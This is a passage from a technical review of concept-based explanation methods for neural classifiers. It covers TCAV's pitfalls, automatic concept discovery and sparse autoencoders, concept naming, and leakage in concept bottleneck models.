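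Schnoor and colleagues also dispute the advice to split the examples. Splitting bases each CAV on fewer pictures, which makes it noisier and pulls the average score towards 0.5. They show that, under the same assumption about errors, a gentler version of their vote matches the split method's expected score with only one CAV and no more variance. Results on bird photographs, with ten attributes, ten species and 250 re-estimated CAVs in each setting, closely matched this prediction. The ranking of concepts hardly changed, so the main gain is a better estimate of each score's uncertainty. Averaging is still reasonable for someone using the standard software, which already does it.

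### Vectors that mean something else

A perfectly stable score can still be misleading. In the bird photographs, some attributes are much more common in certain species, so a CAV for an attribute can partly represent the species, and smoothing does not correct for this. When Schnoor and colleagues gave every species equal weight, the share of images with positive sensitivity sometimes changed considerably.

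Nicolson and colleagues studied the problem, which they call entanglement, with artificial pictures of coloured and textured shapes. They trained one network on pictures in which every combination of colour, shape and texture was equally likely. For the class "striped triangles", only "stripes" and "triangle" had high TCAV scores across several layers. They trained a second network on pictures in which triangles could have any colour but no other shape could be red. For this network, "red" also had a high score, although colour is not part of the class definition.

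Nicolson and colleagues call that score misleading because the network recognised every striped triangle in the test pictures, whatever its colour. This shows that the network didn't need red to recognise them. But red was a reliable sign of a triangle in this data, so the network may still have given it some weight. TCAV can't tell whether the score arises because the network uses red or because the CAV for "red" partly represents "triangle".

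They recommend measuring the angle between CAVs to see which concepts overlap, and treating a high score with suspicion if a related concept could explain it. Similarly, according to *ICON decomposition* (2026), a concept's score includes the contributions of concepts correlated with it, which is a reason to audit several concepts together. Kim and colleagues partly address the problem by using rival concepts as the counterexamples, for instance dotted and meshed textures for "striped". This helps only if the user knows the rivals and can find pictures that show one concept without the other.

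A CAV for "contacts a control server" would have the same problem if the example programs were packed more often than the random ones. The vector would partly represent packing, and a high score might have nothing to do with network traffic.

CAVs also differ between layers. Nicolson and colleagues proved that two CAVs in different layers can have the same effect on every input only if the computation between the layers is linear, apart from a part that repeats exactly along the first CAV, which is unlikely in a neural network. In one network trained on photographs, the "striped" CAV from a late layer indicated that stripes raised the scores for tigers and leopards, but the CAVs from earlier layers did not. Complete disagreement between layers was rare, but for 14% of the concept and class pairs tested in that network, at least a quarter of the layers gave a different direction for the effect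 than the others.

Results can differ between layers, so it helps to test several and trust a result more when they agree. The final layers are a poor choice on their own. If only linear steps remain after a layer, the gradient there is the same for every image, and each CAV's score is exactly 0 or 1. Testing many layers of a large network takes a lot of computation, so *E-TCAV* (2026) proposes a faster approximation.

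TCAV scores can also agree across layers without being meaningful, as Nicolson and colleagues found with a classifier for melanoma, a skin cancer. When the CAVs for medical signs were trained with random counterexamples, they separated new pictures with only 50–65% accuracy. Using pictures in which a doctor had marked the sign as absent raised this to 60–75%, but then the CAVs for opposite signs, such as regular and irregular blood vessels, were often the most similar to each other. The TCAV scores still looked sensible. Irregular signs counted towards cancer, as a dermatologist would expect, and many scores agreed across layers. Nicolson and colleagues concluded that neither set of medical CAVs could give meaningful scores. The explanations were plausible, but there was little evidence that they were faithful, and a user who saw only the final scores would have had no reason to doubt them.

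### The choice of examples

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (*Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, 2023) tested how much a CAV depends on the source of its examples. For one scene-recognition network, they trained CAVs for 32 concepts on each of two public photo collections. The vectors detected their concepts well within each collection, but the average cosine similarity between the two vectors for the same concept was below 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means at right angles. For "rock" it was slightly negative.

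They suspect the cause is the collections' different contents. For example, dogs appear in 12% of the pictures in one collection and 0.5% in the other. The experiment compared vectors, not TCAV scores. Two very different vectors can still give *S* the same sign, so the experiment doesn't show how often a user would reach a different conclusion. A simpler method that matches concept labels to the network's predictions did give different conclusions. It explained "hockey arena" by grandstand, goal and ice rink with one collection, and by plaything and road with the other.

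Ramaswamy and colleagues advise using examples that resemble the classifier's training data, but admit that this is hard because few large collections have concept labels. In pathology, where specialists have to select the tissue images, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) describes TCAV as still mainly a research method whose reliability is highly sensitive to the quality, quantity and diversity of the examples. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025) demonstrated in *Concept Activation Vectors* that the counterexamples matter too, and that anyone who wants a particular result can manipulate TCAV scores.

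Sometimes no single direction fits the examples. In *Concept Activation Regions*, Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022) imagine a layer whose activations form four clusters at the corners of a square, with tigers and zebras at opposite corners and lions and cows at the other two. A network can still separate the four classes perfectly, but no flat boundary separates the striped animals from the unstriped ones. They replace the CAV with a region that can have a curved boundary or several parts, and they report the share of a class's images whose activations fall inside it. The region more accurately describes how the network stores the concept. But the new score no longer uses the gradient, so it shows that zebra activations resemble striped ones but doesn't test whether stripes raise the zebra logit.

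### Difficult concepts and long lists

Explaining a network's "bathroom" label by the presence of a bathtub assumes that the network can recognise bathtubs. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested this assumption by training simple classifiers for concepts on the features of an image network. They scored the classifiers with normalised average precision, which allows a fair comparison between common and rare labels. The median score was 7.6% for the concepts in a widely used collection, compared with 37.5% for the scene classes that researchers explain with them. The scores were 43.3% for "bathroom", 39.9% for "toilet" and 11.1% for "bathtub".

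If a network is worse at recognising bathtubs than bathrooms, it probably doesn't recognise a bathroom by first recognising the tub. A concept method may still give "bathtub" a large role because bathtubs and bathrooms occur together. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using only concepts that are easier to learn than the class, which they call a necessary but not sufficient condition for a correct explanation. The rule is sensible, although low accuracy on a concept may also reflect small objects or poor labels. Causal benchmarks directly test a separate question, whether a concept's score matches the effect of changing that concept.

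Explanations that use many concepts can be hard for people to follow. Ramaswamy and colleagues recruited 125 online workers and gave some of them explanations in which each concept present in a picture added to or subtracted from a class's score. The workers marked which concepts they could see and then chose which of four classes they thought the network had predicted. With 8 concepts, they found 71.7% of those present and took a median of 17.4 seconds per picture, compared with 56.8% and 46.2 seconds with 32 concepts.

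Workers who saw concepts predicted the network's answer with about 64% accuracy, however many concepts they saw. Workers who saw ten example pictures per class but no concepts reached 60.0% in 11.6 seconds. Individual results varied so widely that a gap of four or five points means little. The study also excluded every picture for which the concept explanation pointed to the wrong class, which favoured concepts.

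When the workers could choose between explanations of different lengths, 82% preferred 8, 16 or 32 concepts and only 6% preferred 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues therefore suggest an upper limit of 32, although some methods use hundreds. Even 32 seems high, since the workers missed more concepts with 16 than with 8 and were no more accurate.

A short list makes the choice of concepts more important, and with TCAV the user makes that choice. A dermatologist who notices that many photographs of skin cancer include a ruler can test "ruler" as a concept, but TCAV does not detect a shortcut that nobody thought to test. This is one reason researchers developed methods that find concepts automatically.

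## How are concepts discovered inside a trained classifier?

A user's list of concepts takes a lot of work to prepare and may omit important ones. Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019) point out in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* that the number of possible concepts is unlimited and that each one needs hand-labelled examples. In a network they studied, the most important concept for "basketball" was the players' jerseys, not the ball. They checked 50 basketball photographs in the training data, and 48 contained a jersey. A user listing concepts in advance could easily have left out "jersey".

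Discovery methods look for patterns that recur in the network's activations, measure how much each one affects the classifier's output, and name the patterns last, whereas TCAV starts with a named concept.

### Clustering pieces of images

ACE, introduced by Ghorbani and colleagues, starts with about 50 pictures of one class. It divides each picture three times, into 15, 50 and 80 segments, to capture whole objects, parts and textures. It enlarges each segment to the size of a full picture, runs it through the network and records the activation at one layer. It then uses k-means to group segments with similar activations and discards those that fit their group poorly. Each remaining group is a candidate concept, and its segments serve as the example pictures for computing a TCAV score. For the class "police van", the tyres and the police logo scored as important, but the asphalt did not.

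Later researchers found several faults in ACE. It enlarges each segment and puts a plain fill around it, so a tyre, for example, looks unlike anything in the network's training data and its activation may be misleading. Each segment can belong to only one group, even if it shows both a tyre and the road. ACE also doesn't measure how much information it loses by discarding segments.

### Splitting activations into concepts

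Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020) addressed these faults in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*. Their method, ICE, doesn't cut up the pictures. Like Grad-CAM, it uses the grid that a late convolutional layer keeps, where each position has its own list of activations describing one patch. ICE puts the lists for many patches into a table *V* and looks for two smaller tables whose product comes close to it:

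*V* ≈ *S* × *P*

Each row of *P* is a concept's direction, and *S* gives the strength of each concept in each patch. Non-negative matrix factorisation finds the *S* and *P* that minimise the error, with no negative entries in either matrix.

Take an invented example with four patches, three neurons and two concepts:

| Patch | Activations | Strength of concept 1 | Strength of concept 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
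| Zebra's flank | 6, 0, 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Zebra's neck | 4, 0, 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Grass | 0, 6, 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Legs in grass | 2, 3, 2 | 1 | 1 |

Concept 1 has direction (2, 0, 1) and concept 2 has direction (0, 3, 1). The activation for the flank is 3 × (2, 0, 1), and the activation for the legs in grass is one unit of each concept. K-means would have to assign the legs to a single group. The fit is exact in this example, but real activations are fitted with some error.

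Suppose this is the last layer before the logits. The network averages the patches and gives the three neurons weights of 1, 0 and 1 for "zebra". One unit of concept 1 then adds 2 × 1 + 0 × 0 + 1 × 1 = 3 to the zebra logit, and one unit of concept 2 adds 1. The concepts' average strengths are 1.5 and 0.75, so they contribute 4.5 and 0.75. The zebra logit is the sum of these contributions, 5.25, plus a constant.

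For concept 1, the explanation shows the reader the patches where the concept is strongest (the flank and the neck) and its importance score, but not these tables. The factorisation has no information about stripes, so the reader has to name the concept.

ICE can also run *S* × *P* through the rest of the network and count how often the classifier's answer changes. Zhang and colleagues used this check to compare three ways of finding concepts. Principal component analysis (PCA), which uses directions at right angles and allows negative strengths, preserved the answers best. Non-negative factorisation came close, and k-means was worst. They still preferred non-negative factorisation because people found its concepts easier to interpret, unsurprisingly, since a negative amount of a concept such as grass is hard to picture.

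### Sub-concepts and joint effects

Fel, Picard and colleagues (2023) argue in *CRAFT* that ICE ties concepts too closely to positions, so grass at the top and bottom of a picture can become separate concepts. Their method goes back to pieces of images but uses square crops, which many networks already receive in training. It takes these crops from every image that the network assigned to the class, including misclassified images, because the aim is to explain the network rather than the correct labels.

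CRAFT then factorises the crops' activations, much as ICE does. Late layers tend to merge concepts, so some of the resulting concepts look like mixtures. When a concept is hard to understand, CRAFT takes the 10% of crops where that concept is strongest and factorises their activations again at an earlier layer. This splits the concept into sub-concepts, which non-experts found slightly more coherent in a small test.

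CRAFT also measures importance without TCAV's gradients. It multiplies each concept's strength by a random number between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activations and records the output *Y*, then repeats this many times. If *M*₋ᵢ stands for all the multipliers except concept *i*'s, the total Sobol index of concept *i* is

*T*ᵢ = E[ Var(*Y* | *M*₋ᵢ) ] / Var(*Y*)

This is the share of the output's variance that remains, on average, when only concept *i*'s multiplier varies. If the output is the sum of two multipliers, each concept has an index of 0.5. If it is their product, so that neither concept affects the output when the other's multiplier is zero, each index is 4/7, or about 0.57. The indices then add up to more than 1, which shows that the concepts act jointly. Integrated gradients missed this in the earlier example, where it gave the same attributions for a sum and a product. But variance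 has no sign, so a concept that lowers the output can have the same index as one that raises it.

### Concept maps

Example crops suggest what a concept is, but not where it appears in a new image. To locate it, CRAFT uses an ordinary attribution method to explain the concept's strength instead of the class logit, producing a separate heatmap for each concept.

Gradient-based attribution methods require the rate at which a concept's strength changes with each pixel. This rate is hard to compute here because the strength comes from a search for the best non-negative fit, not from a simple formula. Fel, Picard and colleagues use implicit differentiation, which calculates the rate from the conditions that the best fit must satisfy, without retracing the search.

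In one example from the CRAFT paper, a network labelled a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon "shovel". An ordinary heatmap did not explain the mistake, but CRAFT produced separate maps for two concepts, one that looked like dirt and one that looked like ski pants. Photographs of shovels often show dirt, or people in ski pants clearing snow, so the network had probably mistaken the astronaut's suit for winter clothing.

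This kind of explanation therefore includes attribution and the assumptions behind it. For example, a concept map made with integrated gradients still depends on the choice of baseline.

### Concepts with several dimensions

A method that allows only one direction per concept could split "tyre" into several concepts, because side and front views of a tyre may produce activations that don't lie along one direction. *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)* (Vielhaben, Blücher and Strodthoff, 2023) instead defines a concept as a subspace, which contains every combination of a small set of directions. The method approximates each patch's activation by combining the activations of as few other patches as possible. It groups patches that can approximate one another, then uses PCA to find each group's main directions.

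An activation φ then splits into one part for each concept, φ₁ to φₙ, and a remainder φ⊥ at right angles to all of them. If only averaging and a weighted sum with weights *w* come after this layer, then

logit = φ₁·*w* + … + φₙ·*w* + φ⊥·*w* + constant

This gives two maps for each concept. The length of the concept's part at each position shows where the concept is present, and its product with *w* shows where the concept raises or lowers the logit. For one photograph of a police van, the concepts appeared to be windows and livery, livery alone, blue lights, buildings and tyres. All five raised the logit, and only the remainder, mostly background, lowered it. Across ten classes, the correlation between a concept's presence and its positive contributions averaged 0.45, so a map of where a concept appears is only a rough guide to where it raises the logit.

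The sum would also be exact for randomly chosen subspaces that didn't overlap, because the remainder includes whatever they leave out, so exactness doesn't show that the concepts are well chosen. Vielhaben and colleagues therefore also report the share of the squared length of *w* that the concepts cover. In their experiments, they chose enough concepts to cover half of it, which leaves the other half unexplained.

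MCD's concepts are also hard to tell apart. *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* (Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues, 2025) tries to fix this with HU-MCD, a version that segments images using the Segment Anything Model, a network that outlines objects and their parts. To avoid ACE's plain fill, HU-MCD passes each segment's outline through the classifier along with the image and ignores activations that come only from outside the outline.

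Grobrügge and colleagues asked 41 people to match a highlighted image region to one of five concepts. Participants were right 70% of the time with HU-MCD, 43% with ACE and 31% with MCD, compared with about 20% for guessing. But they recognised only 67% of HU-MCD's concepts. One concept for "tailed frog" was human hands, a likely shortcut that few people would have thought to test for.

Vielhaben and colleagues warned that pushing a concept-discovery method towards recognisable concepts can make a network seem more interpretable than it is. That concern applies to HU-MCD, which uses the Segment Anything Model, because that model learned from outlines that people had approved. HU-MCD may therefore miss a pattern that the classifier uses but that has no clear outline, such as a faint texture across the whole picture.

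### Sparse autoencoders

The methods above usually find a few dozen concepts at most for each class. A sparse autoencoder can learn thousands at once. It is a small network that rewrites an activation *h* as a list of strengths *z* and then tries to rebuild *h* from that list. In a common version,

*z* = TopK(*W*ₑ*h* + *b*), *ĥ* = *W*ₐ*z* + *c*

where TopK keeps the *k* largest values and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts the weights *W*ₑ and *W*ₐ and the constants *b* and *c* to bring the rebuilt activation *ĥ* close to *h*. Each column of *W*ₐ is a concept's direction, like a row of *P* in the zebra example, and *z* corresponds to a row of *S*.

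*Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies a sparse autoencoder to a classifier that sorts news articles by topic. The autoencoder's dictionary has 6,144 items, but only 8 can be active for any one token (a word or part of a word). A user interprets an item by reading tokens that activate it and the surrounding text. Some items mix several concepts or have no clear pattern. Image autoencoders can score each patch separately, as *ConceptScope* (2025) does, so they can also show where in an image a concept appears.

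Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) point out in *Archetypal SAE* that these methods solve nearly the same problem under different constraints. K-means allows one concept per patch, PCA requires concept directions to be at right angles to each other, non-negative factorisation rules out negative numbers, and a sparse autoencoder limits how many concepts can be active at once. In their tests on large image networks, sparse autoencoders reconstructed the networks' activations more accurately than the older methods when the number of active concepts was the same.

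An autoencoder can accurately reconstruct a classifier's activations using concepts that don't matter to the decision. *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification* (2025) addresses this by training a second, simple classifier jointly with the autoencoder to reproduce the original classifier's answers from a small part of the dictionary, which pushes the relevant concepts into that part. For an aircraft classifier, *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that blurring the regions where selected dictionary items were active lowered the evidence for the class more than blurring random regions. It also notes that single items can mix concepts and may not be decisive alone.

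### Do the same concepts come back?

A sparse autoencoder starts training from random weights, and different starting weights can produce different concepts. In one example from Fel, Lubana and colleagues, the second most important concept for "rabbit" had no counterpart when they trained the autoencoder again. They measured stability by pairing the concepts from two runs as closely as possible and averaging the cosine similarity of the pairs. For DINOv2, a general-purpose image network, the average was about 0.5. They take this to mean, roughly, that half the concepts return, but the average could also be 0.5 if every concept returned in a considerably altered form.

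Archetypal autoencoders keep each concept's direction close to a weighted average of real activations, and their concepts agreed much better between runs. But Brzozowski and Chung (2026) found in *Ablating Archetypes* that this agreement came from starting every run with the same dictionary. In a small test on DINOv2, the average cosine distance between two runs was 0.433 for ordinary autoencoders with random starts and 0.243 for archetypal ones. When ordinary autoencoders shared a starting dictionary, the distance fell to 0.068. Agreement between runs is evidence of a real concept only if the runs start from different dictionaries. The test used only pictures of rabbits, so the archetypal method may still help in other settings.

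Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report a more encouraging result in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 autoencoders on the language model GPT-2 and found that, on average, a concept found in one run reappeared in about 75% of the others. Many concepts reappeared nearly every time, and a smaller group almost never did. The stable concepts carried most of the information the model needed for its predictions. The unstable ones differed from run to run but together covered much the same subspace. This supports MCD's premise that the meaningful unit is sometimes a subspace, within which the choice of directions is partly arbitrary.

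Stability also depends on the settings. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), about 64% of concepts were stable with 64 active at a time, and almost none were with 256. Statistics from a single run predicted fairly well which concepts were stable, so users might not need to train many autoencoders. *Aligned Training* (2026) reports better agreement between runs after linking the weights that detect each concept to those that rebuild it.

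Most of these results come from general-purpose models, and there is less evidence for classifiers. *FaCT* (2025) reports stability scores of 0.76 and 0.70 for two layers of the image classifier DenseNet-121, but it compared autoencoders that differed in their number of active concepts, rather than only in their random initialization. Anyone who uses such a concept to explain a classifier's decision should first check that it reappears when the autoencoder is retrained from a different random initialization.

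### Giving concepts names

The simplest way to name a concept is to show people examples. Ghorbani and colleagues asked 30 people to describe ACE's concepts in one word, and on average 56% chose the most common word or a synonym. For one concept, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head", which are different claims about what the network detects. Naming concepts would be harder still for a malware detector, because the examples would be stretches of bytes that an analyst has to decode first.

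Image-text models can automate the naming of concepts. CLIP, the best known, turns pictures and phrases into lists of numbers, which are similar when the phrase describes the picture. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025) uses a model of this kind to name neurons. For each neuron, SemanticLens collects the images that activate it most, crops them to the relevant part and averages their lists. It then picks the label whose list is closest to that average from a user-supplied set. If no label fits better than an empty phrase, the neuron stays unnamed. The same procedure works for directions from a factorisation or a sparse autoencoder. For autoencoders trained on CLIP itself, *Discover-then-Name* (2024) uses a shorter procedure that compares each concept's direction with a large vocabulary.

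Both approaches again rely on a fixed list, this time of names, but neurons that match no name can still be informative. Dreyer and colleagues found three such neurons that were relevant to a network's "ox" class. They inspected the neurons by hand and linked them to Indian people, palm trees and watermarks, all of which often appear in the ox photographs. When they generated pictures of an Indian person pulling a cart under palm trees, with no ox, "ox" was among the network's top five answers for more than half of them.

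A multimodal language model can also name a concept without a list of candidate names. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) uses one to summarise what the images with the highest scores for a concept have in common.

A concept's name can be wrong even if the direction is real and affects the logit. In the zebra example, the top patches for concept 1 show a flank and a neck. "Stripes" fits them, but so do "zebra skin" and "black and white". If the analysis includes only pictures of zebras, the examples can't show which name is right. Pictures of a striped fence and a plain grey horse would help distinguish between them.

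The highlighted location can also mislead. In a transformer, the activation at any patch can depend on the whole picture, so the patch where a concept is most active may not be what activated it. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (Han, Kim and Kwak, 2025) therefore used attribution to trace concepts back to the input. One concept that seemed to detect an open mouth also depended on eyes and a nose, so "roaring face" was a better name.

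Checking names against human labels can be unreliable. *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (2024) reports that, on one collection of human descriptions, calling every neuron "depictions" scored better than any naming method. A more direct check is to remove the named object from a picture and see whether the concept's activation falls. *LINE* (2026) does this with an image generator, which sometimes fails to remove the object or introduces other flaws. If the activation doesn't change as expected, the name could be wrong or the edited picture could be flawed.

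## What changes when the classifier is built on concepts?

Discovery methods leave it uncertain whether each concept's name fits and whether the classifier used the concept. A concept bottleneck model is meant to settle both questions in advance, because its designers name the concepts before training and the model predicts the class from the concept scores alone. The idea predates modern deep learning, and *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived it for deep networks.

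### Concepts first, then the class

The model's concept predictor *g* turns an image *x* into one score per concept, and its class predictor *f* turns those scores into an answer. Every training image needs a class label *y* and a label *c*ⱼ for each concept *j*. Koh and colleagues used 36,369 knee x-rays, for which radiologists had graded arthritis severity and ten signs such as bone spurs. They also used 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 attributes such as wing colour.

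In joint training, both parts learn together by minimising

loss = *L*(*f*(*g*(*x*)), *y*) + λ × Σⱼ *L*(*g*ⱼ(*x*), *c*ⱼ)

where *L* measures the size of an error. The first term penalises wrong classes, the sum penalises wrong concepts, and λ sets how much the concepts count. If λ is 0, the model is an ordinary classifier, and nothing ties a unit labelled "striped" to stripes. Koh and colleagues also tried independent training, in which the class predictor learns from the true concept labels and receives predicted scores only when the finished model is in use.

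A user can overwrite a concept score and run the class predictor again, which is called an intervention. Take an invented model with two concepts:

zebra logit = 5 × striped + 1 × mane

horse logit = −1 × striped + 3 × mane

Suppose the photograph shows a zebra in deep shade, and the concept predictor misses most of the stripes.

| | Striped | Mane | Zebra logit | Horse logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
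| Predicted scores | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| After the user corrects "striped" | 1 | 0.9 | 5.9 | 1.7 |

The model first predicts "horse" with a probability of about 65%, then "zebra" with about 98.5% after the correction. With TCAV, a user can learn that stripes matter but has no such score to correct.

On the x-rays, which are graded from 0 to 3, correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the typical error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. The corrections came from the dataset's own labels, not from a radiologist working with the model, so the result shows what a user who never misjudges a concept could achieve.

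The bottleneck reduced accuracy only slightly, if at all. On the x-rays, the joint model was slightly better than an ordinary network. On the birds, it misclassified 19.9% of photographs, compared with 17.5% for the ordinary network. The bottleneck models also recognised concepts better than linear classifiers that Koh and colleagues fitted to the trained ordinary network's activations, as TCAV does. The bottleneck models got 3% of bird attributes wrong, compared with 9% for the linear classifiers. In another test, each species had its own type of background in training and a different one in testing. The joint model's error rate was 48%, compared with 63% for the ordinary network, probably because many species share each attribute, so the background doesn't reliably predict it.

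### The part that stays opaque

In the zebra example, "striped" contributed 5 × 0.2 = 1.0 to the zebra logit and "mane" contributed 0.9. These figures are faithful by construction, because they are the calculation the class predictor performed. (Koh and colleagues used a small multi-layer network as the class predictor for x-rays. Contributions don't simply add up there, but a user can still change a score and see what happens.)

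The guarantee doesn't cover the concept predictor, which is an ordinary deep network. The design doesn't show how the predictor arrived at 0.2 for "striped", or whether that number reflects only stripes.

Suppose joint training produces a "striped" score of 0.95 for striped animals on grassland and 0.7 for striped animals in a zoo. Both scores count as "yes", so the model's concept accuracy is perfect. But the class predictor can use the difference to tell grassland from zoo, and the explanation will attribute the effect to "striped". Researchers call this leakage, meaning that a concept score carries information about something other than the named concept. Leakage also undermines interventions, because a user who sets the score to 1 erases the information about the background.

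Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) demonstrated leakage in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* by training x-ray models with only one concept in the bottleneck. The true value of a single sign predicted the grade poorly, with typical errors of 0.59 to 0.80, and independently trained models had similar errors of 0.58 to 0.79. Jointly trained models with one concept score had errors of 0.44 to 0.50, close to the 0.42 that joint training reached with all ten concepts. Each of their scores must therefore have carried much more information about the grade than the sign it was named after.

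### Where the concept predictor looks

Margeloiu and colleagues also made heatmaps of the bird concepts, using integrated gradients and two other gradient methods. The heatmap for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and the one for "leg colour" missed the leg. This happened with independent training too, so preventing the two parts from learning together doesn't ensure that a concept predictor uses the right part of the image.

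*Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) reports that concepts with similar scores often have similar heatmaps. For one sparrow, the maps for brown upperparts, a striped breast and a short bill were alike. A user who saw only the striped-breast map might well have found it convincing.

These results warrant caution for two reasons. Margeloiu and colleagues concede that existing heatmap methods may be badly suited to concept predictors. The bird labels are also unusual because Koh and colleagues cleaned them by giving every bird of a species the same attributes, so a network can predict "red legs" by recognising the species from any part of the body. *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (2024) argues that such data can't show what bottleneck models are capable of, and that researchers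 should also test them on data with separate concept labels for each picture. That is a fair defence of the design, but it doesn't help someone whose training data have the same flaw.

### Measuring leakage

Concept accuracy doesn't reveal leakage, as the grassland example shows. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure it with information theory. Let *H*(*y*) be the uncertainty about the class before anything is known about the picture, and let *I*(*a*, *y*) be the amount of that uncertainty that knowing *a* removes. For a concept with true value *c* and predicted score *ĉ*,

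leakage = max(0, [*I*(*ĉ*, *y*) − *I*(*c*, *y*)] / *H*(*y*))

If knowing whether an animal is striped removes 30% of the uncertainty about its class, and knowing the "striped" score removes 50%, the leakage is 0.2. A second measure calculates the same difference for information about other concepts.

In one comparison on artificial data, two models had almost the same concept accuracy (99.3% and 99.5%) and class accuracy (99.0% and 99.1%). When Parisini and colleagues replaced every concept score with its true value, one model performed as well as a class predictor trained on true values, while the other fell 30 percentage points short. The leakage measures distinguished the two models. Across eight datasets, the correlation between leakage and this shortfall ranged from 0.49 for skin lesions to 0.84 for pictures of simple shapes, so leakage helps predict whether interventions will work,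 but far from perfectly.

Raising λ reduced leakage but never eliminated it in models that pass graded concept scores to the class predictor. Leakage also occurred because these scores can hold more information than a yes or no, because the class predictor was too simple for the task, and because concepts were missing.

Researchers have proposed other measures of leakage. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, also use information theory but tested their measure mainly on synthetic data. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) compares how well predicted and true concepts predict the class, starting with the concepts least related to the class. In its example, a model stores the name of a basketball team in the concept "young" because the name helps it predict "male".

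A classifier can get a low leakage score even when its concepts don't explain its decisions. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) measured leakage in four bottleneck designs, and the lowest score by far was 0.002, compared with 0.05 for a standard bottleneck. That design predicts the class from the image instead of from its concepts, so its concept scores leak almost nothing because the decision doesn't depend on them.

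### Is leakage always bad?

The most direct remedy for leakage is to round each concept score to 0 or 1 before passing it to the class predictor. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes these "hard" concepts as an ad hoc limit on the information that can pass. Combined with independent training, rounding removes the incentive to encode extra information about the class in the scores and most of the capacity to do so. Parisini and colleagues measured leakage close to zero in such models. But rounding doesn't control what a score is based on, so a hard "striped" score can still be 1 because the concept predictor detected grassland.

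Preventing leakage can also reduce accuracy. On the bird photographs, Koh and colleagues' independently trained model misclassified 24.0% of pictures, compared with 19.9% for the joint model. The loss is larger when the list of concepts is incomplete, as real lists nearly always are. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) gives the example of a model that must recognise reptiles without the concept "scales". Without leakage, it will do badly. Espinosa Zarlenga therefore argues that some leakage is benign, provided that training also makes the model answer correctly when a user supplies all the true concepts.

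Parisini and colleagues consider a similar case and reach the opposite conclusion. In their example, a model recommends cancer treatment using concepts from a local biopsy, such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which isn't one of the concepts, so the score for tumour grade may also encode that information. If it does, a doctor who corrects the grade changes the recommendation for reasons unrelated to the grade.

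Espinosa Zarlenga's training condition addresses part of this problem, since corrections should then improve the answer, but it doesn't make the explanation faithful. The doctor would still read "tumour grade" as the reason for a recommendation that partly depended on the spread of the cancer. Benign leakage is reasonable if someone mainly wants an accurate model that accepts corrections, but not if they need to know why the model gave its answer.

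### Accurate answers from wrong concepts

Many newer bottleneck models do without concept labels by using CLIP to score how well each concept's name fits a picture. They often start with hundreds of concepts and keep only a few active per picture so that people can read the explanation. Panousis and Marcos (2026) checked in *Clarity* whether the active concepts were correct, using bird photographs with 312 labelled attributes.

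Panousis and Marcos's most accurate model identified 83.2% of the birds correctly, but only 15% of its active concepts were true of the bird in the picture. Another model, whose concept predictor was trained on labelled attributes, identified 77.5% of the birds, and 54% of its active concepts were true. Panousis and Marcos call this a trade-off between flexibility and interpretability, because a model free to use "red bill" for whatever helps it separate species can be more accurate, but its explanations become less true.

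The usual measure of concept accuracy can be high even when most of a model's active concepts are wrong. Most of the 312 attributes are absent from any one bird, so a model gets most of them right by predicting "absent". One model scored 88% on that measure although only 18% of its active concepts were correct. Panousis and Marcos instead use a score called Clarity, the harmonic mean of the share of concepts that are inactive, the share of active concepts that are correct, and class accuracy. A low value for any of the three lowers the score sharply. The two models above score 0.33 and 0.72.

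Fifty people judged whether a model's answer was right by looking only at the active concepts. Their trust closely followed Clarity and had no clear link to the model's accuracy. But measuring Clarity requires true concept labels for every picture, which most users of CLIP-based models lack. Clarity also doesn't measure whether the model read a correct concept from the wrong part of the picture.

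### Tying concepts to places

*SL-CBM* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) builds location into the bottleneck. The model computes a map for each concept from a late layer's grid of activations, then combines these maps with a summary of the whole image to produce the concept scores. A weighted sum of the concept maps gives a map for the class.

Zhang and colleagues tested the model on photographs in which people had outlined 18 attributes, such as horns and tails. About 45% of the area highlighted by its concept maps lay inside the correct outline, compared with 39% for the better of two earlier bottleneck models. On the standard measure of overlap, which also falls when a map misses part of the attribute, the model scored 16.2% and that earlier model 17.1%. The new model's maps are therefore more selective but not more accurate overall, and they still match the outlines poorly. The comparison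 also depends on the heatmap method, because Zhang and colleagues used Grad-CAM to make the earlier models' maps.

The intervention results are more impressive. On bird photographs, correcting concepts improved the new model's answers but made both rival models' answers worse, as one would expect if the rivals' scores carried information that the corrections erased. The new maps still don't fully explain the concept scores, because the scores also depend on the summary of the whole image. The main experiments also used a transformer, where the highlighted patch may not be what activated the concept.

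### Tracing concepts back to pixels

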